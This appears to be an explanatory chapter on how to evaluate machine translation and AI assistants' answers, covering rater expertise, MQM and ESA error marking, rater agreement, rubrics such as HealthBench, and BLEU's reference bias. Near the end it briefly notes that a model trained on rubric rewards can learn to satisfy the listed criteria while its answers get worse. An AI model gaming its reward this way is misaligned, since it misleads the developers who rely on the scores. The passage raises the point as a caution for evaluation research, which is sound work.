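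Expertise is not the only difference between the groups of raters in the table. WMT's German raters included translators, but their ranking was further from the experts' than the crowd workers' was. One likely reason is that WMT had less than one usable rating for every two segments and did not rate all systems on the same documents. The fairest comparison is between crowd workers and professionals on the scale from 0 to 6. But the professionals supplied three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one, so some of the crowd workers' disagreement with the experts is noise that more ratings would have averaged out.

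More ratings would not have fully corrected the crowd workers' scores. In German, their averages for the best and worst of the ten translations were 0.46 points apart, while the professionals' were 1.84 points apart on the same scale. The crowd workers also seem to have had a bias. One of the German human translations was a paraphrase, made by linguists who reworded an existing translation as much as possible. Professionals gave it 4.32, above the best machine's 3.95, but crowd workers ranked it below two machines. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. If so, adding more crowd workers with the same preference would make the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

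The researchers also compared the metrics from WMT 2020 with the MQM ranking, and almost all of them matched it better than WMT's human ratings did. They describe this as metrics outperforming crowd workers, although most of WMT's raters for German were not crowd workers. When only machine translations were compared, the metrics' average Kendall's tau with the MQM ranking was 0.64 for German. It fell to 0.12 when human translations were included, because the metrics' scores did not reflect how much better these were. An automatic score can therefore rank similar systems more accurately than hurried people do and still fail to show that something else is better than all of them.

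In the talk *A journey of MT research*, Freitag (2022) proposed a way to test raters when nobody knows the true quality of a translation. It relies on "anchor points", comparisons whose result evaluators can take as given. For example, human translations should score at least as well as machine translations, and systems adapted to news should do at least as well on news as general systems. Freitag concluded that evaluators should stop using crowd workers, but also noted that professionals are slower and more expensive, and that one person can sway the result in a small pool. Anchor points also go out of date, because once machines match human translators, raters who say so will fail the test.

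### Thirty-four seconds or six minutes

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) investigated how much raters overlook in the output of newer systems. They complain that evaluation reports often call raters experts without describing their qualifications or training. For their study, they chose 497 segments from the English–Russian texts of WMT 2024, each with a human translation and the seven best machine translations. WMT's raters had already judged these translations with ESA.

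Two new groups judged them again. The first was in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English, who needed no degree or experience in translation. They used ESA with extra examples of minor and major errors. The second was 13 professional translators selected by the team through tests and interviews. They used the team's new protocol, RATE, which has fewer error categories than MQM, five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The numbers in the table are for one translation of one segment.

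| | WMT raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ESA | ESA with extra examples | RATE |
| Median time | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters and more than seven times as many major ones. The professional translators spent more than twice as long as the in-house evaluators, but nearly all the additional errors they found were minor. If that holds elsewhere, someone who mainly wants to catch serious errors may get most of the benefit from fluent people who spend two or three minutes on each translation. The comparison is rough because Popov and colleagues had to convert five severity levels into two.

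The more thorough ratings also separated the systems better. On overall scores, WMT's ratings of these segments divided the eight translations into two significantly different groups, while the in-house evaluators' ratings divided them into six and the professionals' into seven. The professionals rated the human translation highest for fluency, with 87.1 points against 84.1 for the best machine, but rated two machines, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, above it for accuracy. This result was more mixed than in 2018, when more careful evaluation had favoured the human translator.

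Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the protocol. That may be true, but their design can't establish it. The in-house evaluators differed from WMT's raters in qualifications, instructions and time taken. The professionals differed from the in-house evaluators in all three respects, and also used another protocol and earned twice as much per hour. No rater worked under both protocols, a limitation the researchers acknowledge and attribute to cost.

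Time alone might account for much of the first difference. WMT's raters marked about 1.1 errors per minute and the in-house evaluators about 1.4, though these rates are crude because they divide an average by a median. The professional translators in the cESA experiment marked about 1.5 per minute, but they took little more than a minute per segment when they saw one translation at a time, so professionals who work quickly apparently don't mark many errors either. But skilled raters may also take longer because they notice more, so the extra time could itself be partly a result of skill.

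It is also uncertain how many of the additional marks are real errors. The translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters found, while WMT's raters marked only 21% of the translators'. The 90% figure is inflated because the calculation counts a segment as a full match when WMT's raters marked nothing in it. The translators marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators found. They may have missed the rest or judged that they weren't errors, and there is no answer key to settle it.

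Five of the six authors work for Yandex, which also employs some of the raters, and one of the eight translations came from a system called Yandex. The company therefore had an interest in the outcome. The system came fifth on the professionals' overall scores, as it had on WMT's, so there is no sign that the new protocol helped it. The team has published its data, so others can check.

### Does the argument carry over to assistants?

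People who think assistants need expert raters can draw on these studies for an argument along the following lines:

1. Raters who lack skill, knowledge or time miss errors that other raters find.
2. What they miss favours some outputs over others, so adding more such raters doesn't solve the problem.
3. Assistants' answers contain errors that most of their raters are in no position to see.
4. These errors matter to the people who ask the questions.

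If all four are true, training on ordinary raters' preferences will reward answers whose faults those raters can't see.

The translation studies support the claim that less well-equipped raters miss errors, but they don't show which kind of expertise makes the difference, and in Toral's retest the non-translators agreed with the translators in two of the three language pairs. There is less evidence for a systematic bias, though the crowd workers' low opinion of the paraphrased translation is a good example. Toral and colleagues also cite earlier work on eleven languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did, and changed very little when asked to correct them.

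The claim that assistants' raters can't see the errors needs its own evidence, because they lack a different kind of expertise than translation raters do. The same six professionals can judge a whole test set of translated news, but a rater of assistants needs to know about plants for one question and contract law for the next. More time can make up for some of the missing knowledge, since a rater with half an hour can look up the signs of nitrogen deficiency, but it helps less when the rater doesn't know what to look for.

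### Experts, crowd workers and LLM judges on long answers

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, from biology to law. Each rater read two answers to a question in their field, chose the better one and explained the choice in a paragraph, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some answers came from the forum Reddit and others from GPT-3, a language model that is now very old.

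The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project whose crowd workers could consult supporting documents. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowd workers in 20. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowd workers. The crowd workers were much more likely than the experts to base their choice on whether an answer was concise or gave specific details, both of which a reader can judge without knowing the subject.

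In one case, an expert objected that an answer about blood clots said blood thinners break up clots, which they can't do. In another, an expert chose between two explanations of baldness and added that both had left out genetics. A crowd worker is unlikely to spot this kind of omission, because nothing in either answer points to it.

These counts probably overstate the difference. The two groups explained choices about different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy. But length can't explain why the crowd workers cited conciseness and specific details more often. The study compares the reasons raters gave, and raters with different reasons may still pick the same answer.

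*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) directly compared experts' choices with those of an LLM judge instead of a crowd. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose between two models' answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4's agreement with the experts exceeded chance by only about half as much as the experts' agreement with each other.

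Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised both figures by four points. With 25 questions, that may be a single question per field. The sample is also too small to estimate the agreement rate precisely. If the 64% means 16 of 25 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

The experts' comments are more informative than these percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. According to Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 often failed to flag such problems. It also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, while the experts wanted short answers that a client could follow.

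The team suspected that models' judgments are closer to laypeople's because most models are trained on laypeople's preferences, so they had ten laypeople per field judge the same answers. The laypeople agreed with GPT-4 more when it judged without the expert role. This fits the suspicion but doesn't show that training is the cause.

A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models repeat human judgments from 20 datasets, which covered translation, summaries, dialogue and other tasks. On graded scales, every model's ratings correlated more closely with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. Another possible explanation is that the experts' tasks were harder for the models, since experts and non-experts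 had often rated different material.

All the judges in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current models know far more about nutrition, psychology and most other subjects. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current judge would do. Validation has the same problem with any model, though. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models can agree because they share a bias. A developer who tests an LLM judge only against crowd workers might find excellent agreement even if the judge misses the same errors as the workers.

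These studies make it likely that specialists see faults in assistants' answers that other raters miss. They provide less evidence about how often this changes which answer wins. To find out, researchers could give the same pairs of answers to specialists and ordinary raters, allow half of each group two minutes and the other half twenty, and plant known errors in some of the answers. This would separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of time, which the Russian study could not do. Planted errors would also test raters better than Freitag's first anchor point. Xu's experts already preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human ones in about 62% of cases, so evaluators can't assume that the human answer is better.

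### What users can judge for themselves

A reasonable objection is that the answer is meant to help the gardener who asked, so a botanist's opinion of it may not matter. Readers of a news translation have fairly similar needs, whereas people who ask an assistant for help each have their own goals.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Xu and colleagues found that ease of understanding decided more choices than any other factor, and did so equally often for experts and crowd workers. Experts have to imagine whether a beginner would understand an answer, which a beginner can report directly. Experts also have professional habits, and the dietitians and psychologists favoured answers that told people to consult a dietitian or a psychologist. That is often good advice, but someone who can't afford either may get more from an answer that helps them directly.

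But people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer. The gardener can tell that the fertiliser plan is clear, but not whether the plants lack nitrogen. If nitrogen isn't the problem, the gardener will only find out weeks later, when the leaves are still yellow. The patient who reads translation B is in the same position if she can't compare it with the German. A confident tone makes this worse for the gardener, who may mistake it for evidence.

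Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had fluency judged by people who saw only the English, and accuracy by people who could also read the Chinese. A similar division would work for assistants. Users could judge whether an answer is clear, relevant and suited to their situation, while specialists check whether it is correct and leaves out nothing important. Specialists are expensive, so a developer might reserve them for questions where a mistake would be serious and a layperson would be unlikely to notice it, such as a question about the dose of a medicine.

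Specialists and users will sometimes disagree, and a developer who averages their scores could let an answer's clarity make up for a dangerous error. It seems better to let the specialist veto answers with serious errors and let users choose among the rest. If the specialist finds nothing seriously wrong with either answer about the tomato plants, the gardener should decide which one is better.

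## Marking errors instead of giving one score

A specialist who vetoes an answer should be able to show what is wrong with it, which a score out of 100 doesn't record. MQM and ESA raters mark each error they find. They highlight the **error span**, which is the stretch of text with the error, and record its **severity**, which is how much the error matters. MQM raters also record the **category**, which is the kind of error, such as a mistranslation or a spelling mistake.

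### MQM step by step

MQM began as a catalogue of possible translation errors, which researchers compiled in two EU projects between 2012 and 2018. Evaluators pick the categories they need from it. The usual version in translation research is the one that Freitag and colleagues set out in 2021:

1. The rater reads the document in order, with the source next to the translation.
2. In each segment, the rater highlights the errors as precisely as possible. Two mistranslated words count as two errors, but if a single stretch of text has several faults, only the worst counts. For an omission, the rater highlights the source words that the translation left out.
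3. The rater gives each error a category. The main ones are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats.
4. The rater gives each error a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but does no such harm. Raters can also record a personal preference as neutral, which costs nothing.
5. A formula converts the marks into penalty points.

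Raters mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst. If a segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors, they mark all of it as a single "non-translation" error.

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |

A segment's penalty is the sum of these points, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. Evaluators average the penalties over raters and segments to get a system's score.

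In translation B of the German doctor's sentence, "The doctor advised her to make the trip", the rater marks "advised her to make" as a major mistranslation, which carries a penalty of 5 points. Translation C, "Doctor has advised to her against trip", has three minor grammar errors: a missing "the" at the start, a superfluous "to" and a missing "the" before "trip". Its penalty is 3 points, so it ranks above B, as it did when the rater scored the translations from 0 to 100. A missing full stop would have added 0.1 to C's penalty.

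Minor punctuation errors carry such a small penalty because they don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them. They are also common. Punctuation accounted for a fifth of the errors that Freitag and colleagues' raters marked in translations into German, and almost none of these were major. A punctuation error that does change the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", gets the full 5-point penalty.

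### Why the weights are a judgment of value

Suppose a clinic has two translations of a letter to a patient. One reads well but gives the wrong day for the appointment, which is a major error. The other gets every fact right but has six minor errors that make it clumsy. If a minor error counts for 1 penalty point and a major error for 5, the letter with the wrong day scores better, with 5 points against 6. If a major error counts for 10, the clumsy letter scores better, with 6 points against 10. The clinic should probably use the higher weight for major errors, whereas a publisher worried about its reputation for good prose might prefer the lower one.

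Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking stable with separating the systems. The MQM standard recommends 10 for major errors and 100 for "critical" ones. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. Their reason for choosing 5 makes sense for ranking systems, but it doesn't take into account how much an error harms a reader.

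*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced ESA, provides some independent support for their choice. The same raters marked errors and gave overall scores, and the weight that best predicted those scores was 4.8. So 5 is close to how those raters weighed errors in English–German translations, though a patient might weigh errors differently.

Other researchers have brought the critical level back with a weight of 25, including those behind *Translating Under Pressure* (2026), a study of translation in emergencies, and *LQM* (2026). LQM also takes the length of the translation into account:

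score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words), or 0 if this is negative

Translation C has seven words and 3 penalty points, so it scores 57. Translation B has eight words, and its score depends on how severe the rater considers its error. It scores 37.5 if the rater calls the error major and 0 if the rater calls it critical.

The weights may matter much less for ranking whole systems. Doubling the points for major errors in Freitag and colleagues' published averages leaves the order of the ten German translations unchanged, except that two adjacent ones tie. Among the English translations, only two adjacent ones swap places. The order changes so little because systems with more major errors mostly had more minor ones too (in German) or about the same number (in English). The weights matter more for single texts and for systems with different strengths.

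### ESA step by step

Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA to be cheaper than MQM. The rater highlights roughly where each error is, clicking once to mark it as minor and again to make it major. The word "missing" appears after each translation, and the rater marks it if the translation has left something out. The rater then scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, where 0 is labeled as no meaning preserved, 33 as some meaning preserved, 66 as most meaning preserved with few grammar mistakes, and 100 as perfect meaning and grammar.

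No formula connects the marks to the score. Adding up penalties would give longer texts worse scores. A paragraph with two major errors has 10 penalty points, and repeating the paragraph doubles the total to 20, although the translation is no worse. One mistake can also lead to two marks. A system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The rater marked both words but gave the sentence a fairly generous 70.

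Kocmi and colleagues also tried applying the MQM weights to the ESA marks and ignoring the slider. These scores agreed less with WMT's own MQM ratings than the slider scores did. When raters set the slider, they apparently consider things that their marks don't capture.

### What marking improves, and what it costs

Marking errors should improve ratings for several reasons. Raters can see the errors they marked when they choose a score. They also have to justify a low rating, which Freitag and colleagues say helps to avoid penalising a translation just because it isn't literal. Other people can check the marks and dispute them.

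Marking errors by category also shows developers what to fix. In the 2020 data, a single score for each system would have hidden that one German system, Tohoku, was outstanding in accuracy but only average in fluency, while another, eTranslation, was excellent in fluency but less accurate.

There is weaker evidence that marking errors makes the ratings themselves more accurate. Kocmi and colleagues compared rankings of 13 English–German translations (78 pairs), one of them human. ESA raters and a new group of MQM raters each ordered about 95% of the pairs the same way as WMT's original MQM raters. WMT's Direct Assessment scores, which involved no marking, did worse and placed the human translation in the second cluster. But different people gave those scores in a separate campaign, so the lack of marking may not be the reason. Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators produced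 almost the same ranking with simple scores as with MQM. They concluded that simple scores seemed sufficient for a campaign like WMT, and that marking would matter more as systems became closer in quality.

A test with damaged translations shows why it may be best to collect both marks and scores. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. MQM raters marked the damaged part 76% of the time, and ESA raters 56%. Yet ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases, while the scores computed from the MQM marks were worse in 78%. ESA raters can lower the score without marking anything, and some evidently did.

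Marking errors takes time. In the same study, the typical MQM rater needed 49 seconds per segment and the typical ESA rater 34. MQM also requires trained raters, who can cost twice as much per hour. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that all this can make rating a segment with MQM up to ten times as expensive as giving it a simple score.

Some of this effort goes into marking errors that readers may not mind. In *Translating Under Pressure*, many translations with MQM penalties still received overall scores of 75 or more. The paper attributes the large number of marked errors to a strict list of error types, which particularly penalised translations that departed from literal wording. It warns against treating MQM as a direct measure of what users will accept.

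### How far raters agree

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that raters who mark spans have to decide both whether there is an error and where it starts and ends. They can agree that there is an error and still disagree about its boundaries.

In translation B, one rater might mark only "advised" and another "advised her to make the trip". If any overlap counts as a match, they agree perfectly. A stricter measure, **character F1**, compares the individual characters they marked:

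F1 = 2 × characters both marked / (characters marked by one + characters marked by the other)

In this example, the formula gives 2 × 7 / (7 + 28) = 0.40, although both raters found the same error. The usual version also gives only half credit when the raters disagree about the error's severity.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured agreement both ways in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, using public ratings from WMT and Apple's own ratings. All three researchers work for Apple. The table shows their results for the WMT data, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The last column gives the range for four language models.

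| | Two human raters | A model and a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| MQM, characters | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| ESA, any overlap | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| ESA, characters | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| ESA, missing text | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.15 |

Two people marking the same text share only about half of their error marks, even when any overlap counts as a match. They agree more on major errors than on minor ones, and very little on missing content.

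Raters disagree partly because they overlook errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement between professional translators who regularly do MQM ratings reached a character F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35. When these raters reviewed their own marks, they deleted about a tenth but added 30% more in one language pair and 41% more in the other. So they had missed many things the first time that they themselves considered errors. They also disagree about what counts as an error, since they deleted at least twice as large a share of a colleague's marks as of their own.

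Agreement on scores is poor too. Almaghout and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often require at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The MQM scores were well below this, and the ESA scores were below it for nearly all languages and kinds of text. Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with an alpha above 0.90, but only because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead and both raters gave them zero. Almaghout and colleagues doubt that 0.667 is a realistic threshold for such a subjective task.

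In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) measured the correlation between the scores of individual pairs of MQM raters in Chinese–English data from 2022. It was 0.29 for one pair, who had 702 segments in common, and between about 0 and 0.13 for the other pairs with at least 250 segments in common. A constant difference in strictness between raters can't explain these low correlations, because it doesn't affect a correlation. Part of the reason may be that many of the translations were good, which leaves little variation for raters to agree on.

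Rankings based on such ratings can still be reliable, because the disagreements partly cancel out in an average. Freitag and colleagues estimated that 951 ratings per system for German translations, and 3,720 for English ones, were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from their full data. A veto applies to a single answer, so disagreements can't cancel out. It would be safer to reserve vetoes for major errors and have a second specialist confirm them.

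### How well automatic systems locate errors

An automatic system that could mark errors reliably would save most of this work. The metrics competition at WMT25 tested how well systems could do this. The main entries and baselines reached an average character F1 of 9 to 13%, compared with 47% for a second human rater (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

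The figure for humans needs some caution. It ranges from 12% for English to Japanese to 93% for English to Maasai, and the 14 results listed by language pair average 40%, not 47%. Languages where raters often marked an entire segment as wrong also inflate it. The Maasai text was often invented, and some translations into Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian were in the wrong language, dialect or script. Without these four languages, the human average falls to 27% and the best automatic average to 11%. For Japanese and Chinese, the second human was only a few points ahead of the best system.

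The human marks used as the answer key are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked about twice as many errors per segment as the human raters, and that many of the extra marks pointed to real but subtle errors. For example, it marked "The battery is working" as a mistranslation of a Chinese phrase meaning that the battery is in use. A system that finds an error the human missed loses points for it. This can't explain the whole gap, however, because the second human was scored against the same incomplete key.

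Some of the failures are mechanical. Almaghout and colleagues asked language models for the position of each error in the text, but at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the models had quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words themselves. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning for two of the four models and kept it at a low level for another. None of the models in these three studies is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can now do.

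### Marking errors in assistants' answers

Researchers have tried similar methods on assistants. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a small and now very old language model, which answered factual questions using passages that contained the relevant information. Paid workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support. If information was missing, they recorded this for the answer as a whole and highlighted the sentences in the passages that contained it, much as MQM raters highlight an omission in the source.

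The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore scored factual accuracy sentence by sentence. The workers also agreed more about each type of error than about which of two answers was better. Marking one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers with each other. A model trained on these marks did better on all three types of error than one trained on preferences.

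Judging sentences separately has a drawback, as one of the paper's examples shows. Asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, the model replied that it takes longer, then explained that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence loses half a point for accuracy and the second gains half a point. The second sentence is true, but it is a poor explanation of the first, and no score for a single sentence can reflect that.

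Claim-by-claim fact checking divides the answer even more finely. In FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, a language model or a person splits a biography into short statements, such as where someone was born. A checker looks up each one in Wikipedia, and the score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. The ChatGPT of that time scored 58%. Wikipedia takes the place of the source text that assistants' answers normally lack, which works for biographies but not for the state of a particular tomato plant. The method also doesn't penalise omissions. An answer with a single supported statement scores 100%, and one with nineteen supported statements out of twenty scores 95%, although most readers would learn more from the second.

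A related approach is to mark **hallucinations**, statements that a model has made up, in the text. A 2025 competition called Mu-SHROOM did this in 14 languages. Its organisers recorded what share of annotators had marked each character, rather than forcing them to agree on one correct span. Systems earned credit for predicting these shares as well as for finding the spans. This seems a sensible way to handle disagreement, and translation researchers could borrow it.

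### Three cases that error marks handle badly

All these methods work best when the fault is in a particular place. Three kinds of answer show what happens when it isn't.

The first is an answer that omits a warning. Someone asks how to remove mould from a bathroom wall, and the assistant correctly explains how to dilute and apply bleach but doesn't mention that mixing it with an acidic cleaner releases chlorine gas. The rater has nothing to highlight, because every sentence is correct. Translation raters can compare a translation with its source, yet their agreement on missing text was only 0.20. Models can overlook omissions too. GPT-4o reported none in Wang and colleagues' first tests, and began to only after the researchers added an example to the prompt. A rater of the mould answer has no source or example to help, so they must already know about chlorine gas.

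An answer can also be correct throughout but fail to address what the user needs. If a gardener asks why their tomato leaves are turning yellow, an assistant might accurately explain how chlorophyll breaks down, which doesn't help the gardener save the plants. A rater could mark the whole answer as irrelevant, but that would be an overall judgment recorded as an error.

Translation has this problem too. The language models in Apple's study gave high scores to Arabic translations in the wrong variety because the translations were accurate, even though the models' instructions told them to give such translations zero. Other faults are spread over a whole document. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, built a system that looks for names and terms translated inconsistently. Some of the errors it found involved several places at once,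 so the researchers had to leave them out of the list of error spans. The overall score in ESA helps here. ESA's tutorial includes a translation in which raters should mark nothing but still give only about 70.

Creative writing is harder still. Suppose someone asks for a poem for a colleague's retirement party. One assistant writes smooth, forgettable verses that would suit anybody, and another writes something funny and touching with two lines that don't scan. Under MQM, the forgettable poem gets 0 penalty points, the best possible score, and the better poem gets 2, because MQM counts errors and gives no credit for strengths. Something similar happens to human translators. In Freitag and colleagues' German data, human translations had more than twice as many penalty points for additions as machine translations. The researchers suggest that translators add words to make the text more fluent.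 Some of these additions may be mistakes, but others may be what readers value in a good translator.

### Listing what should be present

Defenders of detailed evaluation have a good reply to some of this. A rubric can list what a good answer should contain as well as errors, so that the rater notices when something is missing.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, works this way. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria, which 262 physicians helped write. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total of their points divided by the maximum possible.

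A horticulturalist could write a small rubric of this kind for the question about yellow leaves:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names at least two plausible causes | 6 |
| Asks which leaves turned yellow first | 5 |
| Is easy for a beginner to follow | 3 |
| Recommends a fertiliser dose without establishing the cause | −7 |

The answer that lists several causes and asks about the lower leaves earns all 14 points. The confident fertiliser plan earns 3 points for clarity and loses 7, for a total of −4 out of 14. An ordinary rater might well have preferred the plan. The points are value judgments, like the MQM weights, but an expert in the subject sets them in advance and anyone can read them.

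With a rubric, raters also don't have to decide where an error begins and ends, which is difficult. They only have to decide whether the answer as a whole meets a criterion. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that people will agree on this more often than on exact spans, at least if the criterion is specific. Raters can easily check whether an answer "warns against mixing bleach with other cleaners", but they would disagree about whether it "is appropriately cautious" as much as they would about a score from 0 to 100.

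The rubric therefore solves the problem of the omitted warning if its author thought of the warning. Otherwise, the rater will probably miss it too. Adding criteria reduces this risk but creates other problems. Kim and colleagues cite work by Xu and others (2026) on translation judges, in which a wider range of error types helped a model catch more errors but also produced more false alarms. Long rubrics can also count the same quality twice. If one criterion rewards giving several causes and another rewards admitting uncertainty, an answer that lists several possible causes may earn points for both.

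Rubrics help less with an answer that misses the point, because the rubric's author has to know what the person asking wants. An author who knows what the gardener wants can add a criterion such as "helps the gardener to find out what is wrong with the plants", which the lecture on chlorophyll will fail. The conversations in HealthBench could be read before their rubrics were written, but nobody can write a separate rubric for every new question that people will ask an assistant. A general rubric for all gardening questions would need vaguer criteria, which are harder to apply consistently. A language model could write a specific rubric for each new question, but someone would have to check whether the rubric fitted what the person wanted.

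A rubric for the poem can require that it mention the colleague's name and her love of sailing and that it fit on a card, but it can't specify in advance what will make the guests laugh. Asking people which poem they prefer, ideally people who know the colleague, is a better method. Developers who use rubrics as training rewards have a further reason for caution, since a model can learn to satisfy the listed criteria while its answers get worse in other ways.

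For questions with factual answers, it seems best to have a specialist mark the serious errors, check the answer against a short rubric of what it must contain, and then give an overall score without using a formula, as in ESA. If an answer has no marked errors and meets every criterion but still gets a low score, the rubric is probably missing a criterion, which its author can add before the next round.

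## How a reference answer biases the judgment

Unlike a rubric, a reference doesn't show which of its features are essential, so the judge has to decide how far another answer may depart from it. A metric may give a translation a higher score simply for sharing words with the reference, and a person may mark down a correct translation because its wording differs from the reference's. If the reference contains a mistake, either may mark down a translation for being right. The effect on metrics follows from how they work, but researchers have disagreed about the effect on people.

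### How BLEU counts

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares **n-grams**, which are sequences of n words. For each length from one word to four, it works out what share of the translation's n-grams also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes translations that are too short. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c < r and 1 otherwise. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the easy words.

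In the German doctor's example, the reference is "The doctor advised her not to make the trip". Translation A is correct, and translation B has lost the "not". Ignoring punctuation, the matches are:

| | A: "The doctor advised her against the trip" | B: "The doctor advised her to make the trip" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| Two-word sequences | 4 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Three-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
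| Four-word sequences | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Length penalty (BP) | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLEU, out of 100 | 37 | 61 |

The wrong translation scores 24 points higher. If the professional translator had happened to choose A's wording for the reference, A would score 100 and B 41.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets by pooling the counts from all the sentences. Bad luck with the wording of individual sentences then mostly averages out, but pooling doesn't help a system whose style consistently differs from the reference translators'.

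### Are people biased too?

People should do better than BLEU, since anyone who reads A next to the reference can see that they mean the same. For years, WMT relied on this by having raters score translations into English against a reference, so the raters only had to know English. One clear drawback, which Toral points out, is that raters can't score the reference itself, so the test can't show whether a machine translation is better than the reference. In their human parity study, Hassan and colleagues had raters compare translations with the Chinese source instead, because they worried about reference bias in people as well as in metrics.

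Fomicheva and Specia (2016) tested whether seeing a reference translation biases raters in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*. They took 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, and each sentence had four professional reference translations. Four groups of five native English speakers rated how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed, on a scale from 1 to 5, and each group saw a different reference. Five more raters compared the same translations with the Chinese originals.

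The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4, while the group that saw "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0. Raters with the same reference also agreed more, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) of 0.197, compared with 0.163 for raters with different references. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters and recommended using the source text instead.

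The study's own figures give a reason to doubt that raters simply reward wording similar to the reference. The group that gave the highest scores had the reference that shared the fewest word sequences with the machine translations, with a BLEU score of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group that gave the lowest scores had a reference with a BLEU score of 0.16.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, re-analysed the data and found statistical mistakes. The published margins of error were too narrow. Once corrected, the margins for the two levels of agreement overlapped, so the data don't show whether the levels differ. The differences between the groups' averages were no better as evidence, because they spanned 0.76 points, while individual raters who had the same reference differed by as much as 0.97.

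Ma and colleagues then ran their own test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation while looking only at the source and the machine's version. Such a **post-edit** should differ from the machine translation only where the machine made a mistake, so a rater who uses it as the reference has no reason to penalise wording that is correct but unusual. Crowd workers scored 100 translations from Chinese to English and 70 from English to Spanish against an ordinary reference and, separately, against the post-edit. Each score was the average of at least 15 ratings. If ordinary references bias people, correct translations with unusual wording should score badly against the ordinary reference but well against the post-edit.

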